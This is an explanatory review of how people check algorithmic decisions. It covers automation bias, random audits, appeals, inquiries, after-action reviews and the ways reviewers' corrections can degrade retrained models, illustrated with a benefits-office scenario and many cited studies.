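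Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, used ChatGPT-5.1 and inserted errors into three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light rating its answer to each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. A benefits office could use a similar signal to direct officials' attention, but it would show green for any mistake that all the models shared, such as one caused by the same missing record.

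Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the group with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues later found a larger benefit when doctors received the AI's opinion as a fixed step in the process.

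It is harder to tell whether doctors catch errors in working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but it does not show how often they caught its mistakes, because the comparison measured only how similar the notes were.

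### Judges and risk scores

In courts, it is particularly hard to tell whether a decision was correct. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to get around this problem in a study of bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have. A court that looked only at the average would miss the judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm's decisions.

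Some overrides that look like mistakes reflect a goal other than reducing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that risk scores in criminal sentencing in Virginia led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old is not necessarily making a worse decision, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend.

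*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises experiments in which online workers predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and whether borrowers would fail to repay. Seeing an algorithm's prediction made the workers more accurate in almost every version of the task. But they could not reliably judge how accurate their own or the algorithm's predictions were, and in all but one version they relied on the algorithm as much when it performed badly as when it performed well.

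Participants' adjustments also varied with the defendant's race. When the algorithm's score was higher than the participant's own estimate would have been, it had a 25.9% stronger influence on predictions about black defendants than on those about white defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the algorithm's score when the defendant was black. An audit of the algorithm alone would find neither effect. The participants had none of a judge's training or responsibility, so the effects may differ in size in court.

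### When people may adjust a prediction

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured how being able to change a recommendation affects accuracy. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at one technical university, to predict how American school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, which were equally accurate and almost always nearly identical. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

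People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change its predictions, and letting them make changes raised that figure by 7 percentage points. But the changes made the predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when nobody could adjust them.

These people changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were no more likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were at least 26 points off, and 64% of the others. Their adjustments to the least accurate quarter were also smaller, at 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the others. They had the same nine facts about each student as the model and no feedback on earlier answers, so nothing on the screen showed which predictions were bad.

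The loss of 0.6 points is small, and an organisation might accept it if staff would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm. The experiment cannot show whether accepting the loss would be worthwhile, because the alternative to the algorithm was an equally accurate person.

### Child welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The strongest field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how call workers there decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool condensed hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score, and official guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores.

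*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes a scoring tool that miscalculated information about families' previous contact with child welfare services. Workers' decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow a score that this fault had distorted. They had the caller's account and could look up the correct information in the county's records. They also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation based on what they had heard and their own experience. Racial and economic disparities in the resulting decisions were smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

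Because of the fault, the researchers could compare the score on the screen with the one the tool should have shown, and test directly whether reviewers tended to override wrong scores. But even a correct score is only a prediction, and matching it does not prove that a child was safer.

Two later trials measured what happened to children. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm as they decided which cases to investigate. They report that, across 4,681 cases, hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the tool than when they decided alone. Workers with the tool looked more carefully at other information that the algorithm had drawn attention to. An early abstract reported that they became less likely to investigate families with high predicted risk and more likely to investigate those with low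 predicted risk.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe their randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records. In response, supervisors provided more services and foster placements for the children with the highest scores and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

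One group of workers moved away from the algorithm's ranking and the other moved towards it, and both got better results. An official watching only the agreement rate would have judged at least one of the schemes a failure. Both trials compare people who have an algorithm with people who don't, so they show that advice can improve human decisions. They do not by themselves show that the workers' overrides improved on the algorithm's own decisions, which is what the benefits office needs to know.

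### Why the results differ

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. This is consistent with reviewers being unable to tell which outputs are wrong. Such reviewers would bring a more accurate algorithm's results down closer to their own level, but still benefit from the advice of a less accurate one.

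Independent information can improve reviewers' judgments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. On average, the background information improved their performance but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the image. If a shadow on an X-ray raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the radiologist may count the same evidence twice.

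The Allegheny workers could draw on a phone call and a database, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the facts the model had already used. In the benefits office, a claimant's tax record would serve the same purpose as that database.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. But even an obvious error can sway people. In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous witness statements so that the evidence clearly pointed one way. When it pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's answer first still leaned towards innocence on average, but they put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for people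 who judged first.

The mammogram and aneurysm studies suggest that experience helps people notice that something is wrong. The experienced readers presumably learned much of their skill without an AI's help, and reviewers who train with one from the start may not become as skilled.

Workload is harder to compare, because most experiments give reviewers less work than they would have in an office. The doctors in Pakistan had only six cases and more than 12 minutes for each. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI's advice more weight when they were short of time.

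Errors are also far more common in experiments than in many real queues. The mammography study made 30% of its later suggestions wrong, and the two chatbot trials put errors into half the cases. At the benefits office's original error rate of 5%, an official who spends 15 minutes on each file sees a wrong suspicion about once every five hours. At 1%, the official may approve correct proposals for 25 hours, or more than three working days, between errors.

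## How review after the action works

Under backward review, the benefits office stops all 10,000 payments and then looks for the 500 mistakes. A mistake reaches a reviewer only if the office draws the case in a random audit, the claimant appeals, or something goes wrong badly enough to prompt an inquiry.

| | What starts it | Record it needs | What it can put right | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
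| Random audit | A draw from the list of all decisions | The full list, and the evidence for each case drawn | The cases in the sample, and others with the same fault | Most individual errors, and faults that affect few people |
| Appeal | An objection from the person affected | Notice of the decision, the reasons for it and the person's own evidence | That person's decision, including arrears | Errors against people who don't appeal, and errors in people's favour |
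| Inquiry | Harm, a near miss or a run of complaints | Inputs, output, software version and what staff did | The process, and sometimes the cases of everyone it affected | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

### Random audits

Because an audit sample is random, its error rate is an estimate of the error rate among all decisions. To identify errors, the auditor needs a right answer to compare with each decision. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes one way to get it, which is to review a set of cases more intensively than usual. For example, an auditor might telephone each suspended claimant in the sample and ask for payslips, which would take too long for all 10,000.

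If 1% of decisions are wrong, a randomly drawn case has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that *n* cases are all right is 0.99ⁿ, so:

**chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 299 cases takes about 75 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. An auditor who finds no errors in the 299 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

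Measuring the error rate takes more cases than detecting an error. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 299 would contain about 15 errors on average, but the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5% by chance. To halve that margin, the office would have to audit about 1,200 cases.

These figures hold only if auditors are always right. If auditors recognise only 60% of errors, they need 498 cases to have the same 95% chance of spotting one. They may also reject correct decisions. Auditors who catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct decisions would report an error rate of 2.6% when the true rate is 1%. If the true rate were 5%, they would report 4.9%, which is close only because they would miss about as many errors as they would wrongly reject correct decisions.

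A random sample also gives little information about small groups. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claimants live near the Irish border, and the algorithm wrongly suspended half of them. A sample of 299 would include about six of these claimants, three of them wrongly suspended. An auditor might well attribute those three errors to chance. An office that suspects a problem with one group should draw extra cases from it.

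Auditors can also start with the most suspicious cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) scores each hiring decision by how strongly bias seems to have affected it. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest scores found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. Starting with the highest scores is therefore a far better use of a small staff if the aim is to find people to compensate. But an error rate estimated from those cases alone would be badly inflated, and a score designed to detect bias might not pick up a missing flight record. An office that wants both to find people to compensate and to estimate the error rate needs to review some random cases as well.

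### Appeals

Suppose that 10% of the 500 people whose payments were wrongly suspended appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Then 40 of the 50 people who appeal get their money back, which corrects 8% of the errors. The other 460 people still go without their money. More careful hearings would help little, because even a perfect tribunal could correct only the 50 errors that people appeal.

The office will know what share of appeals succeed, but this says little about how often the algorithm is wrong.

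| Wrongly suspended | Of these, appeal | Correctly suspended people who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Success rate of appeals | Error rate of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| 500 | 50 | 150 | 40 | 20% | 5% |

An algorithm that makes 500 errors and one that makes 100 can both have an appeal success rate of 80%, for instance if 40 of 50 appeals against each succeed. If another 150 people who were correctly suspended also appeal and lose, the rate falls to 20%, even though the algorithm is no more accurate.

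In most fields, nobody can count the errors that people did not appeal. Sport is an exception because cameras track every ball. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, with an automated system giving the final ruling. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that 53.6% of 8,447 challenges succeeded. Among pitches close to an edge of the zone, umpires were wrong 19% to 22% of the time, depending on the type of pitch. The success rate was much higher than this error rate because players challenged calls they had reason to think were wrong, though they also left many wrong calls unchallenged.

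Professional tennis has a similar system called Hawk-Eye, which uses cameras to work out where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Challenges corrected 33.8% of the balls that officials had wrongly called in and 21.6% of those wrongly called out. Players have a limited number of challenges but very rarely run out, so the limit alone does not explain why most mistakes stood.

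A person who loses a benefit may not even know there is something to appeal, whereas a tennis player sees the ball land, objects on the spot and gets an answer almost at once. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of American states that failed to tell people about an algorithmic decision, explain it adequately or say how to appeal. Cost, lack of time and not knowing their rights can also keep people out of court. If these obstacles are greatest for the poorest claimants, who are least able to absorb a wrongful loss of benefits, appeals will correct the smallest share of errors in their cases.

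The kind of explanation matters too. Some researchers propose giving people a list of changes that would have produced a different result. Such a list can help someone whose data are correct, for example by showing a loan applicant which debt to pay off. It's no use to a family whose return journey is missing from the travel records, because they need to see the data to point out the gap.

Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The submitters disagreed about what the ability to contest a decision involves but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals.

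### Inquiries

An inquiry starts with an event, such as an injury to a patient or a surge of phone calls like the one that alerted HMRC. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for hospitals, based on the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications to learn from them rather than assign blame. Staff report the event and save the evidence, and a panel from several professions reconstructs what happened. The panel then decides what to change and names a person to make each change by a set date.

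The evidence includes what the AI system received, what it produced, who used it, which version was running and what the user saw. Some of this is easy to lose, because investigators may be unable to reproduce an output after the vendor updates the system. When logs are missing, the panel still finishes its review but records the gap as a possible weakness for the hospital to fix.

One of the paper's illustrative cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that can cause severe harm if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. A patient with an incomplete medication history asks for a refill, and a pill bottle from elsewhere suggests daily use. The AI system accepts the bottle as correct. The panel distinguishes this failure from the incomplete history, which exposed the weakness. It then recommends a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes the drug, with a pharmacist reviewing high-risk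 refills.

Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 points. But their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, so clinicians at other hospitals might not agree so easily. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure prevents accidents.

Inquiries also depend on a problem attracting attention. If a family goes without its Child Benefit and doesn't complain, there is neither an appeal nor an inquiry. An office that relies on inquiries may therefore fix a rare, dramatic fault and leave a common one in place.

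### The after-action review

In an after-action review, people go back over an event by answering questions in a set order. They can use it after routine work as well as after an accident. The US Army developed the method in the 1970s, after the Vietnam War, when morale was low and missions had not gone as intended. According to *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011), soldiers meet after a training exercise to discuss what they had planned, what happened, why it happened and what to do differently. A facilitator keeps the discussion on learning rather than criticism, and recordings of the exercise help correct false memories.

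Bliss and colleagues noted that, after more than 30 years of use, tests of the method were still few and anecdotal. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies, which Dodge and colleagues cite, found a moderate benefit overall. Those studies examined people reviewing human performance.

Dodge and colleagues' version for AI, known as AAR/AI, is for one person assessing an AI system rather than a team assessing itself. It has seven steps:

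1. Define the rules of the review.
2. Explain the AI system's objective.
3. Ask the reviewer what should happen.
4. Ask what did happen.
5. Ask why it happened, and show the reviewer the system's explanation.
6. Ask what the reviewer would change, and whether they would let the system make such decisions for them.
7. Draw lessons from all the decisions together.

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision or small group of decisions. In the benefits office, an auditor might read a claimant's file and write that payments should continue because she has a job in Belfast. The auditor would then see that the algorithm suspended her payments, trace the suspension to a missing return flight and suggest checking payroll records.

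In the early studies of AAR/AI, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, 2020) and Dodge and colleagues observed and questioned people who used the procedure. Participants said that it helped them organise their thoughts, but neither study compared them with people who did not use it.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI, and assigned 33 to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched an AI agent lose a game based on StarCraft II and saw the same diagrams of the moves the agent had considered and the results it had predicted.

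The diagrams contained 10 faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two units of a certain type in a round, though the rules allowed only one. Participants without the procedure described what the agent had done and then marked problems in any order. Participants with the procedure also had to explain why the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They had to finish each row of a diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

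On average, people using the procedure found 23.3% of the faults, compared with 8.0% for those who didn't use it. A larger share of their reports also identified a real fault (17.9%, compared with 11.6%). This share matters because people can find more faults simply by reporting everything as a fault.

In Khanna and colleagues' study, people using AAR/AI found on average about three times as large a share of the faults as people without it. That is a large improvement, but they still missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and most of the problems they reported were not among the ten. Khanna and colleagues describe people using AAR/AI as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure, 5.9, is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 10% of people find a fault without help, multiplying the odds by 5.9 raises the share to about 40%,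 which is four times as many.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a benefits office. The researchers told participants that the agent would lose and asked them to look for problems, whereas an auditor may read dozens of correct decisions before reaching a wrong one. They exaggerated some of the faults because people in trial runs rarely found the originals. They also cut the diagrams down to the parts with relevant information, and few real systems display their predictions so openly. The group using the procedure also spent more time on the task, which may explain part of the benefit. Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues explain in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* that the pandemic forced the team to run the experiment with participants at home, where the researchers could not control distractions. Distractions would usually make a difference between groups harder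 to detect, so they are not a reason to doubt the result.

Later researchers have used or adapted the procedure without repeating this comparison. In *How Far Are We?* (2023), Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues gave 22 students software engineering tasks and had those who used ChatGPT answer the AAR/AI questions. The answers revealed five kinds of fault in ChatGPT's help. But all the students who used ChatGPT also used the procedure, so the study cannot show how many faults they would have found without it.

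*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who play Minecraft with an AI teammate. Players can replay a finished game from either side's viewpoint and ask GPT-4 why the teammate acted as it did. This could make step 5 much easier, but Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on robots in which language models gave clear explanations that were not always accurate. A reviewer could therefore get a convincing but false account of the error.

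### Hindsight, missing records and unseen outcomes

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows that a family was living in Belfast all along may think anyone should have noticed the gap in the flight records. *Team Performance*, a practical guide to this kind of review, recommends writing down expectations before looking at results, because people unconsciously change their memory of what they expected. Step 3 of AAR/AI serves the same purpose. Khanna and colleagues' experiment does not show how much that step helps, because both groups wrote down a prediction before seeing each decision.

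A reviewer of a past decision often has to answer two questions that call for different evidence. The reviewer should use all the evidence now available to decide whether the family should get its money back, but only what the official could have known at the time to decide whether the official acted reasonably. A reviewer who confuses the two questions may blame an official for missing evidence that did not yet exist, or refuse to repay a family because the original decision looked sensible. The office can avoid this by showing the reviewer the original file and recording the reviewer's judgement of the official's conduct before revealing any later evidence.

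To review a decision after it takes effect, the reviewer needs a copy of the file as it was on the day of the decision. If the database has since overwritten an address or a travel record, the reviewer cannot tell whether the algorithm misread the data or the data were wrong. Even an exact copy will lack information that nobody recorded, such as the return journeys in the Child Benefit case.

A family can prove later where it was living, but when a judge detains a defendant or a lender refuses a loan, the evidence that would expose a mistake never appears. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can distort records.

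*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) gives the example of a hiring manager who is biased against Black applicants and accepts only those who seem likely to do exceptionally well. The company's records then contain few Black employees, but those few perform better than a typical Black applicant would. An algorithm that learns from these records will overestimate how well Black applicants perform and so favour them. An auditor who looked only at employees' performance would see excellent results but not the good applicants whom the manager turned away. An organisation can look for such errors by accepting a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would refuse. A lender may be able to afford that, but a court may not be willing to release defendants at random.

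### How the prospect of correction changes the first decision

The calculations so far assume that the possibility of review doesn't change the first decision. This may not be true when people make that decision. The best evidence comes from tennis, although there an algorithm reviews human officials rather than the reverse.

Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye tracked the ball in both periods. Once players could challenge, officials became more likely to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share mistakenly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among those up to 20 mm inside it, the share mistakenly called out fell by 4.1 points.

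Officials seem to have shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, probably because these are less awkward to correct than mistaken "out" calls. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and everyone knows who won it. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. The players may argue with that decision, and even a replay cannot restore the interrupted rally.

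After a public reversal, they also became less likely to repeat that type of mistake in the same match. Lee and colleagues found a similar response among baseball umpires but could no longer detect it in the umpire's next game.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became less careful when they expected someone else to catch their errors, which is a common worry about review. Before review was introduced, officials got 13.9 of every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line wrong. With review, they got 12.5 wrong and challenges corrected 3.4 of those, leaving about 9. Better first calls made up nearly 30% of the improvement in these raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between the matches, the improvement in first calls was small enough to be due to chance.

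The shift towards "in" calls is also less certain than it looks in the headline figures, because tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

When claimants can appeal, a fixed algorithm still produces the same outputs, but the managers who set its threshold might change it, and the officials who approve its proposals might decide differently. People appeal against wrongful suspensions but hardly ever against wrongful payments. Officials who dislike having their decisions overturned may therefore let more doubtful payments continue. An office that used its old error rates to predict the effect of a new appeals system would miss this change. The result could be better or worse than it expected, depending on how much harm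 each kind of error does.

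## How corrections are fed back into the algorithm

After an override or a successful appeal, the algorithm will make the same mistake about the next person unless somebody changes its data, rules, threshold or weights. Feedback means using reviewers' corrections to make these changes. It can also make an algorithm worse, because some corrections are wrong and many errors are never corrected.

### From an override to a new version

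If an official in the benefits office overrides the algorithm's proposal to suspend a claimant in Belfast, the log records the algorithm's output, the official's decision and a reason, such as "came home through Dublin". Without the reason, the log would show only that the official disagreed with the algorithm. A second official then judges the case without seeing the first one's decision, and if the two disagree, a third decides.

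If the override stands, an analyst works out why the algorithm was wrong.

| Fault | Example | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The travel records lack the return journey | Check payroll records before proposing a suspension |
| Bad rule | The rule omits an exception for medical treatment abroad | Add the exception |
| Bad threshold | The algorithm proposes suspension on weak evidence | Require a higher score |
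| Case outside the model's scope | The claimant works at sea, and the training data included nobody like that | Send such cases to a person |

The analyst makes the change and tests it on held-out cases, which nobody used to design it. If the new version passes, the office releases it, perhaps for a small share of claimants at first, and monitors its errors. A higher threshold, for example, will prevent some wrongful suspensions but also let some wrongful payments continue.

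Restoring the Belfast claimant's payments affects one person. Changing a rule affects everyone it covers, and an analyst can usually identify them by reading the rule. Retraining fits the model to a new set of examples and can change its outputs for people whose cases look nothing like the corrected ones. A single override is enough to justify restoring a payment and may expose a gap in a rule, but it is weak grounds for retraining a model.

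Some commercial software separates correcting a decision from retraining the model. UiPath's *Human-in-the-loop validation* describes a system that sorts incoming messages and asks a person for help when its confidence is low. The person's correction lets the work continue but does not retrain the model. The software tags the message as an exception, and a trainer labels it later for possible use in training. This protects the training data from incomplete or biased labels, but the model may keep making the same mistake until the trainer gets to it.

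Other systems use corrections without retraining. They look up similar past cases and show them to a language model alongside the new one, so a wrong decision in the records can affect the next case immediately. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 65 borderline requests, such as refund claims. They showed the model three near-copies of each request and changed only the recorded decisions. Switching all three from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request, the effect was only 9 points.

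Yao and colleagues also had a second model decide the stored cases again before the first model saw them. They aimed to cut the effect of wrong records by at least 70%, but the estimated cut was 31% to 50%. That estimate was statistically uncertain, partly because the second model also made mistakes.

### When 39% of the overrides are mistaken

At the original error rate of 5%, officials who catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs produce these records in a month:

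| | Official overrode | Official confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm was wrong | 300 | 200 |
| Algorithm was right | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 490 | 9,510 |

Suppose the office treats every official's decision as the right answer. It counts 490 errors, an apparent error rate of 4.9%. As with the fallible auditors, this is close to the true rate only because missed and invented errors almost cancel out. Even so, 390 of the labels are wrong.

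The office relies mainly on overrides to decide what to change in the algorithm, but 190 of the 490 (39%) are mistaken, and these mistakes do not cancel out in training. The mistaken share rises as the algorithm improves. When only 1% of proposals are wrong, the same officials make 60 correct overrides and 198 mistaken ones, so 77% are mistaken.

A large training set can average out some mistakes if they are random, but officials may miss the same kind of error repeatedly. If most of the 200 missed errors involve families who came home by land, retraining will strengthen the algorithm's false association between returning by land and living abroad.

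Testing on the same labels would hide the damage, because an algorithm that reproduced all the officials' mistakes would score 100%, while a perfect algorithm would disagree with 390 of the 10,000 labels and score 96.1%.

### Labels that follow the algorithm's answer

Reviewers who see the algorithm's answer first may also move their labels towards it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community discussions by theme. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model.

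On the main set of 200 quotations, about vaccines and health, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided group's labels. F1 penalises both missed and unnecessary labels and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unaided group's labels and 19 times in the other group's. The suggestions did not save time.

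The online workers were labelling material with several reasonable readings, so the assisted labels were not necessarily worse. But those labels could not serve as an independent test of GPT-4, because GPT-4 had influenced them.

Choosing different reference labels can also change whether human review seems to work. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI system. The system had been trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. Judged by that collection's labels, AI help clearly raised the students' accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and found 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, judged by the panel's labels, AI help raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%,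 which was not statistically significant. The AI may still have helped, since the panel members often disagreed before they conferred and 27 images is a small sample.

### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

Nobody learns the outcome of some decisions, so better reviewers would not solve the selective labels problem. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from lending, bail and child welfare. A child welfare agency sees whether a child is removed from home only if it investigates the report.

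Developers commonly train and test a model on the cases with known outcomes, as though they represented everyone. The test then leaves out the same people as the training data. Coston and colleagues cite earlier work on consumer lending in which differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

Feedback can't correct mistakes that go unrecorded. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) analyses a recommender system that shows people only the items it expects them to like. The system can learn that an item it showed was unwelcome, but not that people would have liked an item it hid. Similarly, if staff in a benefits office review only the people an algorithm flags, their overrides can identify people it flagged wrongly but not people it should have flagged and didn't.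 In lending, this biases the algorithm towards caution, because the lender's records show which loans went bad but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

Repeatedly retraining a model only on accepted cases can push it to an extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which every accepted case turns out well. Retraining then pushes the model's parameter to its highest permitted value, because nothing in the data counts against a higher value.

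### When a model's decisions become its next training data

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions change the data that developers later use to retrain it. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) study a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient is dying, doctors may offer only palliative care. The patient may then die, and the prediction will look correct in the record.

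In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with treatment and 100 would die anyway. A model that predicts death correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the 900, a false alarm rate of 20%. In the worst case, doctors withhold treatment from all 260 flagged patients, and all of them die. Only 31% of the model's warnings were correct, but all of them look correct in the records. A model retrained on these records learns to make the same 180 mistakes with more confidence.

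Adam and colleagues simulated this loop with about 31,000 real patient records. They trained models on data from the late 1990s, updated them every year until 2019 and relabelled each false alarm as a death. The models became worse at predicting who would really die, although a hospital relying on the relabelled records might think they were stable or improving. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the simplest model deteriorated much less than the large neural networks, which were better at fitting the false labels.

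The threshold with the best initial F1 score produced a false alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower initial score cut that rate to 9% and performed better on average in the later years. A developer who considers only initial performance could therefore choose the worse threshold.

Correcting some of the labels slowed the decline. When only half of a model's false alarms became false labels, it deteriorated less than a model that made half as many false alarms but had none corrected. This is encouraging for human review, but the simulation corrected cases at random. Reviewers who miss the same kinds of error as the algorithm would leave those kinds of error in the data each year.

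Adam and colleagues tested three automated methods for detecting the false labels created by the feedback loop, and on a set of credit records none did better than chance. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death, but this also removes the model's correct warnings.

Adam and colleagues also cite a proof about predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues from 2018. If a city sends patrols to areas in proportion to the crime that patrols discover there, all of them eventually go to the area that had slightly more crime to begin with. Suppose a patrol finds 11 crimes in area A for every 10 that it would find in area B, and the city starts with equal numbers of patrols in each. After *n* rounds:

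**patrols in A ÷ patrols in B = 1.1ⁿ**

Area A has 72% of the patrols after 10 rounds and 99% after 50, although it has only 10% more crime than the other area. Dividing patrols in proportion to the underlying crime rates would give it 52%.

A feedback loop can also make an accurate model appear inaccurate. If a correct warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows that the patient was flagged and survived. A model retrained on such records may underestimate the risk to similar patients if they go untreated. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) finds that a replacement score can be miscalibrated because the old score was already influencing treatment.

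Never retraining a model would prevent these loops, but the model can become less accurate as conditions change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, it was right 83.0% of the time without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months was no better, at 85.7%. The model's predictions do not affect who gets admitted in a simulation like this, so the test measures the benefit of newer data but not the risk of a loop.

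### Getting better labels

To limit anchoring in the labels, Adam and colleagues recommend recording a doctor's opinion both before and immediately after the prediction for a random fraction of patients, since doing so for every patient would disrupt doctors' work. In the benefits office, having officials judge 500 random cases a month before they see the recommendation would take 125 hours, or one official's time. This would show how much the recommendation was swaying officials, although they also make mistakes without its influence.

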